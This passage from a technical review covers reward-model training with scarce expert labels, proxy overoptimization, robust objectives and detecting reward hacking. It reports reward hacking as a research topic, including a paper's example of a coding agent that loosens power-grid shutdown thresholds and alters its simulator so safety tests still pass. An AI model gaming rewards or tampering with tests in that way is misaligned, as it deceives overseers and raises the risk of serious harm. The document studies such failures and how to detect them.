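Bias matters more over a long run because it pushes the parameters in the same direction at every step, while independent noise partly cancels. But the noise is independent only if each step uses new gold labels, as the theory of both methods assumes. Suppose the laboratory takes 100 steps of size 1, with $B=0.03$ and a true gradient that stays the same. The typical error in the total movement is:

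| Estimate | 100 new gold labels at every step | Same 100 gold labels throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Best unbiased | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Judge only | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| ABC-Align's best weights | 2.4 | 2.7 |

The unbiased estimate is much better when every step uses new gold labels, but that takes 10,000 of them. With only 100, the same sampling error repeats at every step and builds up just as a bias does, so it is better to accept some of the judge's bias. The case for unbiased gradients is therefore weakest when gold labels are very scarce.

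A related problem is that ABC-Align chooses its weights from the noise in one batch. The DPO experiment with the fewest gold labels had about 3,000, but only 8 in each batch. If $S=0.36$ and $B=0.1$, the formula gives $a^*=0.18$ for a batch of 8 and 0.99 for all 3,000. Much of the noise in a batch averages out over a pass through the gold data, so weights tuned to single batches can introduce far more bias than the laboratory needs to accept.

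Frankel and colleagues also describe a version that removes the remaining bias. It keeps a running average of the difference between the judge and gold gradients, and subtracts $1-a$ times this average from each estimate. With step sizes tuned to the length of the run, the bound on the average squared gradient then shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$. This too relies on new gold labels. If the labels are fixed and the running average settles at $g_{\text{pair}}-g_{\text{gold}}$, the estimate becomes

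$$g_{\text{gold}}+b\,(g_{\text{pool}}-g_{\text{pair}}),$$

which is PP-SSL with $\lambda=b$, and the noise that ABC-Align was meant to avoid returns. The paper reports no experiments with this version.

### Experiments

Frankel and colleagues began with simulated preferences, using 50 gold-labeled pairs, 5,000 pairs labeled by a teacher (their term for the judge) and a linear reward model with 20 features. When the teacher was accurate, ABC-Align nearly matched training on the teacher's labels alone and beat PP-SSL, the doubly robust estimate and gold-only training. ABC-Align's accuracy declined gradually as they made the teacher more biased. But the biases were mild. With these settings, even the most biased teacher would typically misrank only about 7% of pairs.

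For a more realistic test, they trained a reward model on the Skywork Reward Preference dataset, fitting only the final scoring layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They treated 1%, 5% or 10% of the original labels as gold and randomly flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the rest to simulate a teacher. ABC-Align had the highest accuracy on held-out pairs in all nine settings. With 1% gold labels and 20% flips it reached 77%, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for gold labels alone.

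As in the DDPO tests, the majority still favors the better answer after the random flips. The flips bias the gradient, but this does little harm when the test measures only whether the model ranks pairs correctly.

Another test compared the adaptive weights with fixed ones, at 5% gold labels and 10% flips. A fixed mixture of about 20% gold gradient and 80% teacher gradient reached 69%, slightly better than adaptive ABC-Align at 68%. The best fixed $\lambda$ for PP-SSL gave 67%, and its adaptive version 64%. The fixed mixture puts no weight on $g_{\text{pair}}$, so it makes no correction based on the paired items. Much of ABC-Align's advantage may therefore come from giving the scarce gold labels more weight than ordinary pooling does, although the adaptive version finds a good weight by itself. The paper doesn't explain why all four figures are well below the 77% from the main test, even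 though that test had fewer gold labels and more flips.

The DPO experiment trained all the parameters of Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs, with 10% random flips. The table shows how often the trained policy gave the preferred answer in a held-out pair the higher implied reward:

| Share of gold labels | Gold only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
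| 5% | 64% | 67% | 69% | 72% |
| 30% | 68% | 70% | 72% | 75% |

With 5% gold labels, ABC-Align predicted preferences better than gold-only training did with six times as many gold labels. Nobody compared the answers that the trained policies wrote, so those answers may not be better.

For GRPO, the same model trained on GSM8K-style math problems, writing eight answers to each. An automatic correctness check supplied the gold reward on 5%, 10% or 30% of the problems, and a noisy reward model scored the rest. With ABC-Align, the model solved 72.1% of held-out problems with gold rewards on 5% of the training problems, and 75.2% with gold rewards on 30%. PP-SSL scored 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower, and the other methods scored lower still.

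Only one language-model experiment varied the quality of teachers whose errors were systematic. Frankel and colleagues replaced the random flips in the reward-model test with labels from smaller reward models, whose disagreements with people were concentrated on matters of style such as length and formatting. They used 5% gold labels:

| Teacher | Agreement with people | Gold only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
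|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

These results are better evidence that the method can cope with a biased judge. But a better trade-off between bias and variance doesn't easily explain the last row. Like CLIP's labels in the image experiments, an untrained teacher's labels should add nothing, and PP-SSL did no better than gold labels alone. Frankel and colleagues say that ABC-Align shifts its weights back toward gold-only training here, which would explain an accuracy of 66% but not 71%. The unexplained gain may come from a change in the effective step size or less overfitting to the gold labels, for example, and the same cause may account for some of the gain in the other rows.

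## How the proxy fails under optimization, and what fresh gold feedback restores

A judge can agree well with the experts before training and still lead the policy to its worst answer. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Starting probability | Quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
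| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy reward gives 60% weight to quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature, such as padding. The bad answer scores 1.0 on this feature, and the others score 0.2 and 0.3.

Under the starting policy, quality and proxy reward have a correlation of 0.88, because nearly every answer is good or fair and the proxy ranks those two correctly. A random sample of 100 answers would contain about two bad ones, too few to make the proxy look unreliable. But the bad answer has the highest proxy reward, so a policy that maximizes the proxy always gives it, and average quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

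In between, quality first improves. Under the usual penalty $\tau$, the best policy again multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{S/\tau}$ and rescales, where $S$ is the answer's proxy reward. Weakening the penalty has this effect:

| Penalty $\tau$ | Bad answers | Average proxy reward | Average quality | Quality if trained on gold | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.88 |
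| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.886 | 0.70 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.900 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.900 | −1.00 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 0.900 | −1.00 |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | 0.900 | |

Quality peaks where the correlation reaches zero, and this is no accident. Writing $G$ for quality and $\pi_\tau$ for the policy trained with penalty $\tau$,

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\tau}[G]}{d(1/\tau)}=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\tau}(G,S).$$

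Further optimization therefore helps only while proxy and gold are positively correlated *under the current policy*. The correlation of 0.88 is for the starting policy's answers, but training changes how often each answer appears.

When a laboratory's goals may change, Gans recommends keeping a broad policy and choosing among its answers afterward. This preserves answers that a new goal might favor, but it doesn't protect against a flawed proxy. If the laboratory generates 4 answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, the kept answer's average quality is 0.84. With 100 answers, at least one is bad 87% of the time, and the average quality of the kept answer drops to 0.47.

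### Measuring overoptimization

*Overoptimization* is training against a proxy past the point where gold performance peaks. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). According to Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the proxy reward in that study kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

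The gold standard was a stronger reward model, which made it practical to score the policy throughout training. The study therefore shows how two reward models' scores diverge under optimization. The gold score could peak earlier or later if people supplied the gold labels.

A more recent theoretical treatment is Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They assume that training finds the exact optimum of the penalized objective. The increase in average proxy reward is then

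$$\tau\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\tau)\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy. This is positive whenever training changes the policy, so a rising proxy reward is no evidence that the answers are getting better.

The change in average gold reward is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(G,\ \frac{e^{S/\tau}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{S/\tau}]}\right).$$

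The fraction is the trained policy's probability of giving an answer divided by the starting policy's. At $\tau=0.005$, it is about 35 for the bad answer and 0.6 for the good one, and the covariance is −0.19. An ordinary correlation uses $S$ in place of this fraction, so the rare bad answer hardly affects the correlation.

In principle, the laboratory could use this formula to predict the result of training by grading answers sampled from the starting policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that such estimates usually stabilized with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt, but more slowly when the penalty was weak. They scored their samples with a reward model, whereas predicting the gold reward would require experts to grade the answers. The prediction could still be wrong if the sample missed rare answers. In the example, there is a 13% chance that 100 graded answers include no bad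 one. The laboratory would then predict a quality of 0.9 at $\tau=0.005$, when the true value is 0.555.

The paper also compares training on the proxy with training on gold. If the proxy overrates an answer by 0.15, training on the proxy makes that answer's odds against a correctly scored one $e^{0.15/\tau}$ times as high as training on gold would. This factor is 1.35 at $\tau=0.5$, 4.5 at $\tau=0.1$ and 20 at $\tau=0.05$.

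The loss from using a proxy doesn't always grow as the penalty weakens, though Monteiro Paes and colleagues' conclusion that it does is a fair description of the risk. In the example, the loss falls from 0.062 at $\tau=0.1$ to 0.038 at $\tau=0.035$, then rises to 0.5 in the limit. If the proxy ranked the good answer first, the loss would shrink to zero. A weak penalty makes the result depend on the proxy's top-ranked answers, so it does harm when the proxy overrates them.

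They also prove an upper bound on the loss for bounded rewards:

$$C_\tau\times\mathrm{SD}(G)\times\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(S-G)^2]}.$$

The last factor is the proxy's typical error on the starting policy's answers. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.16 and the typical error is 0.22, so their product is 0.034. Since the loss approaches 0.5, $C_\tau$ must reach at least 15. So when the penalty is weak, a small average error before training guarantees little about the loss.

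Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested several methods on summaries and safe responses, comparing how much reward each gained for a given distance from the starting policy. Choosing the best of many samples came close to the theoretical maximum, while GRPO and PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, fell well short. The comparison used the same reward that the methods were optimizing. If that reward is a flawed proxy, the method that increases it most efficiently may also exploit the proxy's errors most efficiently.

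### Guarantees that fail when the policy changes

Flip rates and bounds on the gap estimated from old answers may not hold for the answers that training produces, and the corrected average becomes biased, as in the earlier padding example. The bandit guarantees also assume that each arm's average reward stays fixed, but that average can drift if the arm is a template that a changing policy fills in.

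Weighting the old grades by density ratio can correct for the change in the policy's answers, but here it loses most of the information in those grades. At $\tau=0.005$, 100 grades from the starting policy provide about as much information as four new ones by the usual rule of thumb, because the roughly two bad answers among them carry 69% of the weight.

Fresh grades are much more informative here because optimization makes the overrated answers common. To see ten bad answers, the experts would have to grade about 500 answers from the starting policy, but only about 15 from the policy at $\tau=0.005$. If the laboratory then lowers the bad answer's reward below 0.62, further training favors the good one. With many possible answers, training may next favor another answer that the proxy overrates, so the laboratory would have to repeat the process.

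### Training in rounds with fresh expert feedback

Ye and Benton tested this process on their two tasks, writing short stories and writing experiment plans, with Claude Opus models as the experts. Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, trained on 500 story prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 trained on about 300 research proposals. The expert gave each answer a detailed critique and a score out of 100. The starting proxy was the policy's original model, grading with the expert's instructions.

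The measure of success was the *performance gap recovered*, which is a method's gain in average score as a percentage of the gain from training directly on the expert's scores. Direct training raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Training on the original proxy raised it by only about 3 points for stories and 7 for plans, recovering 8% and 39% of the gap.

Even these low figures relied on expert feedback. Ye and Benton had the expert evaluate the policy every 50 to 100 training steps and kept the last version before its score fell, which a laboratory couldn't do without expert grades.

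Their main method works in rounds:

1. The expert grades answers from the current policy.
2. The researchers use the critiques and scores to update the proxy.
3. The policy trains against the updated proxy.
4. Every 50 steps, the expert grades 100 new answers. If the average score hasn't fallen significantly, training continues. Otherwise the process returns to the first step.

One way to update the proxy is to change its instructions. The expert model received ten answers, along with its own critiques and the proxy's, and wrote a grading rubric meant to bring the proxy's judgments closer to its own. Ye and Benton generated 20 candidate rubrics for stories and 10 for plans. They kept the three rubrics whose scores correlated best with the expert's among answers to the same prompt, and averaged the scores from those three.

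The other way is to fine-tune the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. Here the researchers collected a large batch of grades at the start and a smaller one every few hundred steps, without checking for overoptimization in between. The smallest version for stories began with 3,000 grades and added 1,500 in each later round, while the largest began with 20,000 and added 10,000.

The table shows the results, with approximate numbers of expert grades worked out from the savings Ye and Benton report:

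| Method | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: expert grades | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: expert grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on expert scores | 100% | 150,000 | 100% | 100,000 |
| Original proxy | 8% | For stopping only | 39% | For stopping only |
| Rubrics, updated in rounds | Up to 35% | 3,000 | 35% | 3,300 |
| Fine-tuned proxy, fewer grades | 80% | 7,500 | 100% | 10,000 |
| Fine-tuned proxy, more grades | 100% | 50,000 | 100% | |

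For stories, rubrics recovered about 12 percentage points of the gap per thousand expert grades, and the smallest fine-tuning runs recovered about 11. The largest fine-tuning runs recovered 2, and direct training on expert scores recovered 0.7. Rubrics are therefore about as efficient as light fine-tuning, but their gains level off much sooner, with performance barely rising after the first update in either task.

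For plans, the rubrics were no better than the original proxy, which had already recovered 39% of the gap. Fine-tuning recovered the whole gap with a tenth of the expert grades, which would cut human grading time from about 33,000 hours to 3,300.

Other ways of using the feedback did less well. Showing the proxy a few of the expert's gradings as examples led to faster overoptimization than rubrics did. Using separate examples for each prompt recovered about 35% of the gap for stories with 5,000 grades, but did not help with plans. Using the feedback to improve the policy's instructions, without training the policy, recovered none of the gap for stories and 25% for plans.

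Carefully choosing which answers to write the rubrics from didn't help either. Ye and Benton tried random answers, answers on which the proxy's repeated scores varied most, and answers on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. The choice mattered less than chance differences between two rubrics written from the same answers.

### Why written feedback helped

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy to predict only the expert's scores, using as many grades as the largest fine-tuning runs. Each update brought the proxy's scores back into line with the expert's, but the policy was overoptimizing the proxy again within 200 training steps. In contrast, a proxy that learned from the critiques without the scores did as well as one that learned from both, so human experts might not need to give scores.

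The comparison doesn't show exactly why critiques helped. The proxy trained only on scores also gave its own score without writing a critique first. It could have done worse because it skipped that reasoning, because its labels were less informative, or both.

A further test suggests that fresh answers matter. Ye and Benton restarted story training from the original policy, using proxies from different rounds. Training with the second- or third-round proxy recovered the full gap, but training with the first-round proxy, which had learned only from the original policy's answers, did not.

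All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on answers close to the original policy's, but the later proxies agreed better on the different answers the policy wrote after several hundred training steps. The later proxies had also seen more grades in total, but if that were the main reason, we would expect them to do better on the original policy's answers too.

All these results are limited because a language model supplied the gold standard. The expert for plans comes from the same developer as the policy and proxy, so all three may share preferences that human researchers don't have. Ye and Benton studied two tasks with one or two runs per method, and they ended the expert-score training by hand when the answers became too repetitive. "100%" therefore means matching the performance at that stopping point, which may not be the best possible.

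### Where the expert grades went

Most expert grades in the rubric experiments went to checking the proxy and choosing between versions of it. For each round of story training, the method used:

- 800 grades to compare the candidate rubrics,
- 100 grades for every 50 training steps, to check for overoptimization,
- 10 grades to write each rubric, so at most 200 for all 20 candidates.

For plans, the comparison used 960 grades and the rubrics used at most 100. The method reused the checks' grades in later comparisons, so four rounds of story training needed only about 3,000 grades in total.

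Comparing rubrics takes many expert grades because estimated correlations are noisy. Rubrics typically differed in correlation by about 0.1. If the true correlation is 0.5, an estimate from 100 independent grades has a standard error of about 0.075, which is too large to choose reliably between rubrics. With 800 grades, the standard error is about 0.03. The same grades can be used to test every rubric, so testing more rubrics takes no more of the expert's time.

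Ye and Benton found overoptimization difficult to reverse, so checks for it are necessary. A warning sign that needed far fewer expert grades would help, and they tested the most obvious one, the correlation between the expert's and the proxy's scores under the current policy. If it is positive, a small training step on the proxy should raise the expert's score, as in the three-answer example. In practice, this test nearly always predicted an improvement, even when the expert's score was falling.

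One reason may be that updating a language model doesn't change each answer's probability independently. In the example, making one answer more likely doesn't affect the ranking of the others. But a language model uses the same parameters to produce every answer, so rewarding slightly longer stories can suddenly lead to very long or incoherent ones. One story run collapsed when the answers became much longer and started switching languages. Correlation was still useful for choosing between similar proxies, but it couldn't replace expert checks.

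### How precise a proxy a capable optimizer needs

Ye and Benton's policies were weaker than their experts. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a far more capable optimizer with a fixed proxy. They argue that unless the proxy contained an impractical amount of information about what people want, the result would be worse than doing nothing useful.

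The argument concerns *consequentialist* rewards, which depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. The designer sets the proxy first. The agent then learns how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

The result depends on comparing an uninformed policy with one that maximizes an uninformed reward function. An untrained robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Let $V_0$ be the best average value of a policy chosen without any information about the world or people's preferences, and $\bar V$ the best average value from maximizing an uninformed reward function. Marklund and colleagues assume that $\bar V$ is close to zero and far below $V_0$. They call performance catastrophic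 if it falls below some threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two.

The theorem also assumes that an outcome's value is independent of what the agent can bring about, and that values are independent across outcomes. Let $p$ be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. A proxy that keeps performance above the threshold must then contain at least

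$$\frac1p\;\mathrm{KL}\big(V^\dagger\,\|\,\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\big)$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the value from maximizing the best uninformed reward, and the divergence is between two yes-or-no variables with the given probabilities of "yes".

The divergence reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Identifying a single safe outcome isn't enough, because the agent may be unable to reach it, so the proxy has to rank a long list of alternatives correctly.

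Suppose the threshold is 0.5, $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001, and any particular outcome is reachable with probability one in a billion. The divergence is about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so comparisons alone would have to number at least 4 billion. Other information about human preferences, such as text people have written, would also count toward the total.

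The assumption that outcomes are independent is the easiest to dispute. People don't have to judge every possible future separately, because similar futures usually have similar value. A second theorem allows for this by sorting outcomes into groups, where every outcome in a group has the same value but the groups' values are independent. The bound keeps the same form, but $p$ is now the probability of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that $p$ would remain tiny because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

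That depends on how broad the groups are. If some group is reachable 90% of the time, the bound in the example falls to about 4.4 bits. Someone who rejects the conclusion could point to a broad goal such as keeping the power on, but such groups contain very different outcomes. In the paper's example, a coding agent that manages a power grid gets rewards for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. There are fewer outages, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout is higher.

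The paper's conclusion is more hopeful for less capable agents. Marklund and colleagues limit optimization with a penalty for leaving the best uninformed policies. They prove that however few bits the designer can provide, some proxy and some level of optimization improve on $V_0$, as long as those policies aren't always equally good. The three-answer example has the same pattern, with a peak of 0.862 at $\tau=0.035$. However, the theorem only proves that a suitable proxy and level exist, so the laboratory still wouldn't know how to find them or how large the improvement would be.

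The theory also doesn't cover proxies that change during training. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer could keep updating the proxy while watching the agent, or let the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They don't establish when this would prevent a catastrophe. Ye and Benton's rounds are a small-scale version of the idea, but a bad story does no lasting harm, while expert feedback given after an agent causes a blackout can only prevent another one.

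### Robust objectives

The laboratory can train a policy that does tolerably well even if the proxy is wrong, instead of collecting more gold feedback. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) maximizes the policy's worst-case reward over all reward functions within some distance $\delta$ of the proxy.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet argue that this is too cautious. Their alternative, *distributionally robust regret optimization* (DRRO), compares the policy with the best possible policy for the same reward function, and minimizes the largest shortfall. If $\delta$ limits the total error across all answers to a prompt, the largest shortfall is

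$$\delta+\max_i(S_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_iS_i,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of answer $i$. The worst case places the whole error on one answer that has a high proxy reward but that the policy seldom gives. To guard against this, the policy spreads its probability over several high-scoring answers. In practice, the method adds a bonus to the rewards in a GRPO-style algorithm and needs no gold labels during training.

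In the three-answer example, hedging recovers only part of the quality lost by maximizing the proxy. The untrained policy has an average quality of 0.743, and maximizing the proxy lowers it to 0.40. With $\delta=0.1$ and no penalty for leaving the starting policy, DRRO gives the bad answer 60% of the time and the good one 40%, for an average of 0.60. DRO splits evenly between them and reaches 0.65. No choice of $\delta$ raises DRRO above 0.63, because the proxy rewards don't show which of the high-scoring answers is overrated.

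DRO did better than DRRO here because the proxy's ranking is wrong, and DRRO relies on that ranking more. When the ranking is mostly right, DRRO should have the advantage. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues report these peak gold rewards on held-out prompts:

| Method | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| DRRO | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| DRO | 0.79 |

A laboratory can reach the peak only if it stops at the right time, which again requires gold feedback. It also has to choose $\delta$. If $\delta$ is very small, DRRO maximizes the proxy. If $\delta$ is very large, the optimal policy in theory gives every possible response equal probability, and nearly all of a language model's possible responses are nonsense.

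Another protection is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if each model's errors average to zero over independent training runs, the gap in reward between a policy trained on the average of $k$ models and the gold-trained policy shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt k$. They note that the result does not cover systematic bias.

### Detecting a policy that exploits the proxy

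*Reward hacking*, a common cause of overoptimization, means getting a high reward by exploiting flaws in how the designer defined it. A detector for reward hacking could show when to stop training or ask the experts for more grades. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested six detectors in 15 environments, mainly video games, simulated robots and navigation tasks.

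Two of the detectors need the true reward. One flags unusual ratios of proxy to true reward, and the other flags a drop of more than 0.5 in their correlation over 50 time steps. Measuring the true reward is feasible in a game, where a program can check whether the agent completed the level. For research plans, it would require the expert grades that the laboratory is trying to use sparingly.

The other four look for odd reward patterns, unusual sequences of actions, implausibly high scores, and tampering with the reward calculation. They would probably miss the failure in the three-answer example, because the bad answer's reward of 0.64 is barely above the good answer's 0.62 and the average reward rises smoothly as the policy gets worse.

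On 2,156 episodes that experts had labeled, the combined detectors found 81.7% of the reward hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms depends on how common hacking is. If 20% of those episodes involved hacking, these figures imply false alarms on about 5.6% of normal episodes. If only 2% involved hacking, 23% of the same detectors' alarms would be correct.

Shihab and colleagues also tested ways to prevent hacking. These reduced hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled experiments but lowered performance by 9.1%. They expect the trade-off to be harder in practice, partly because agents may adapt to the detectors. If an alarm only triggers an expert check, a false alarm wastes some expert grades. Missing a case of hacking is more serious, because the policy keeps training on a proxy it has learned to exploit, and Ye and Benton found the damage hard to undo.
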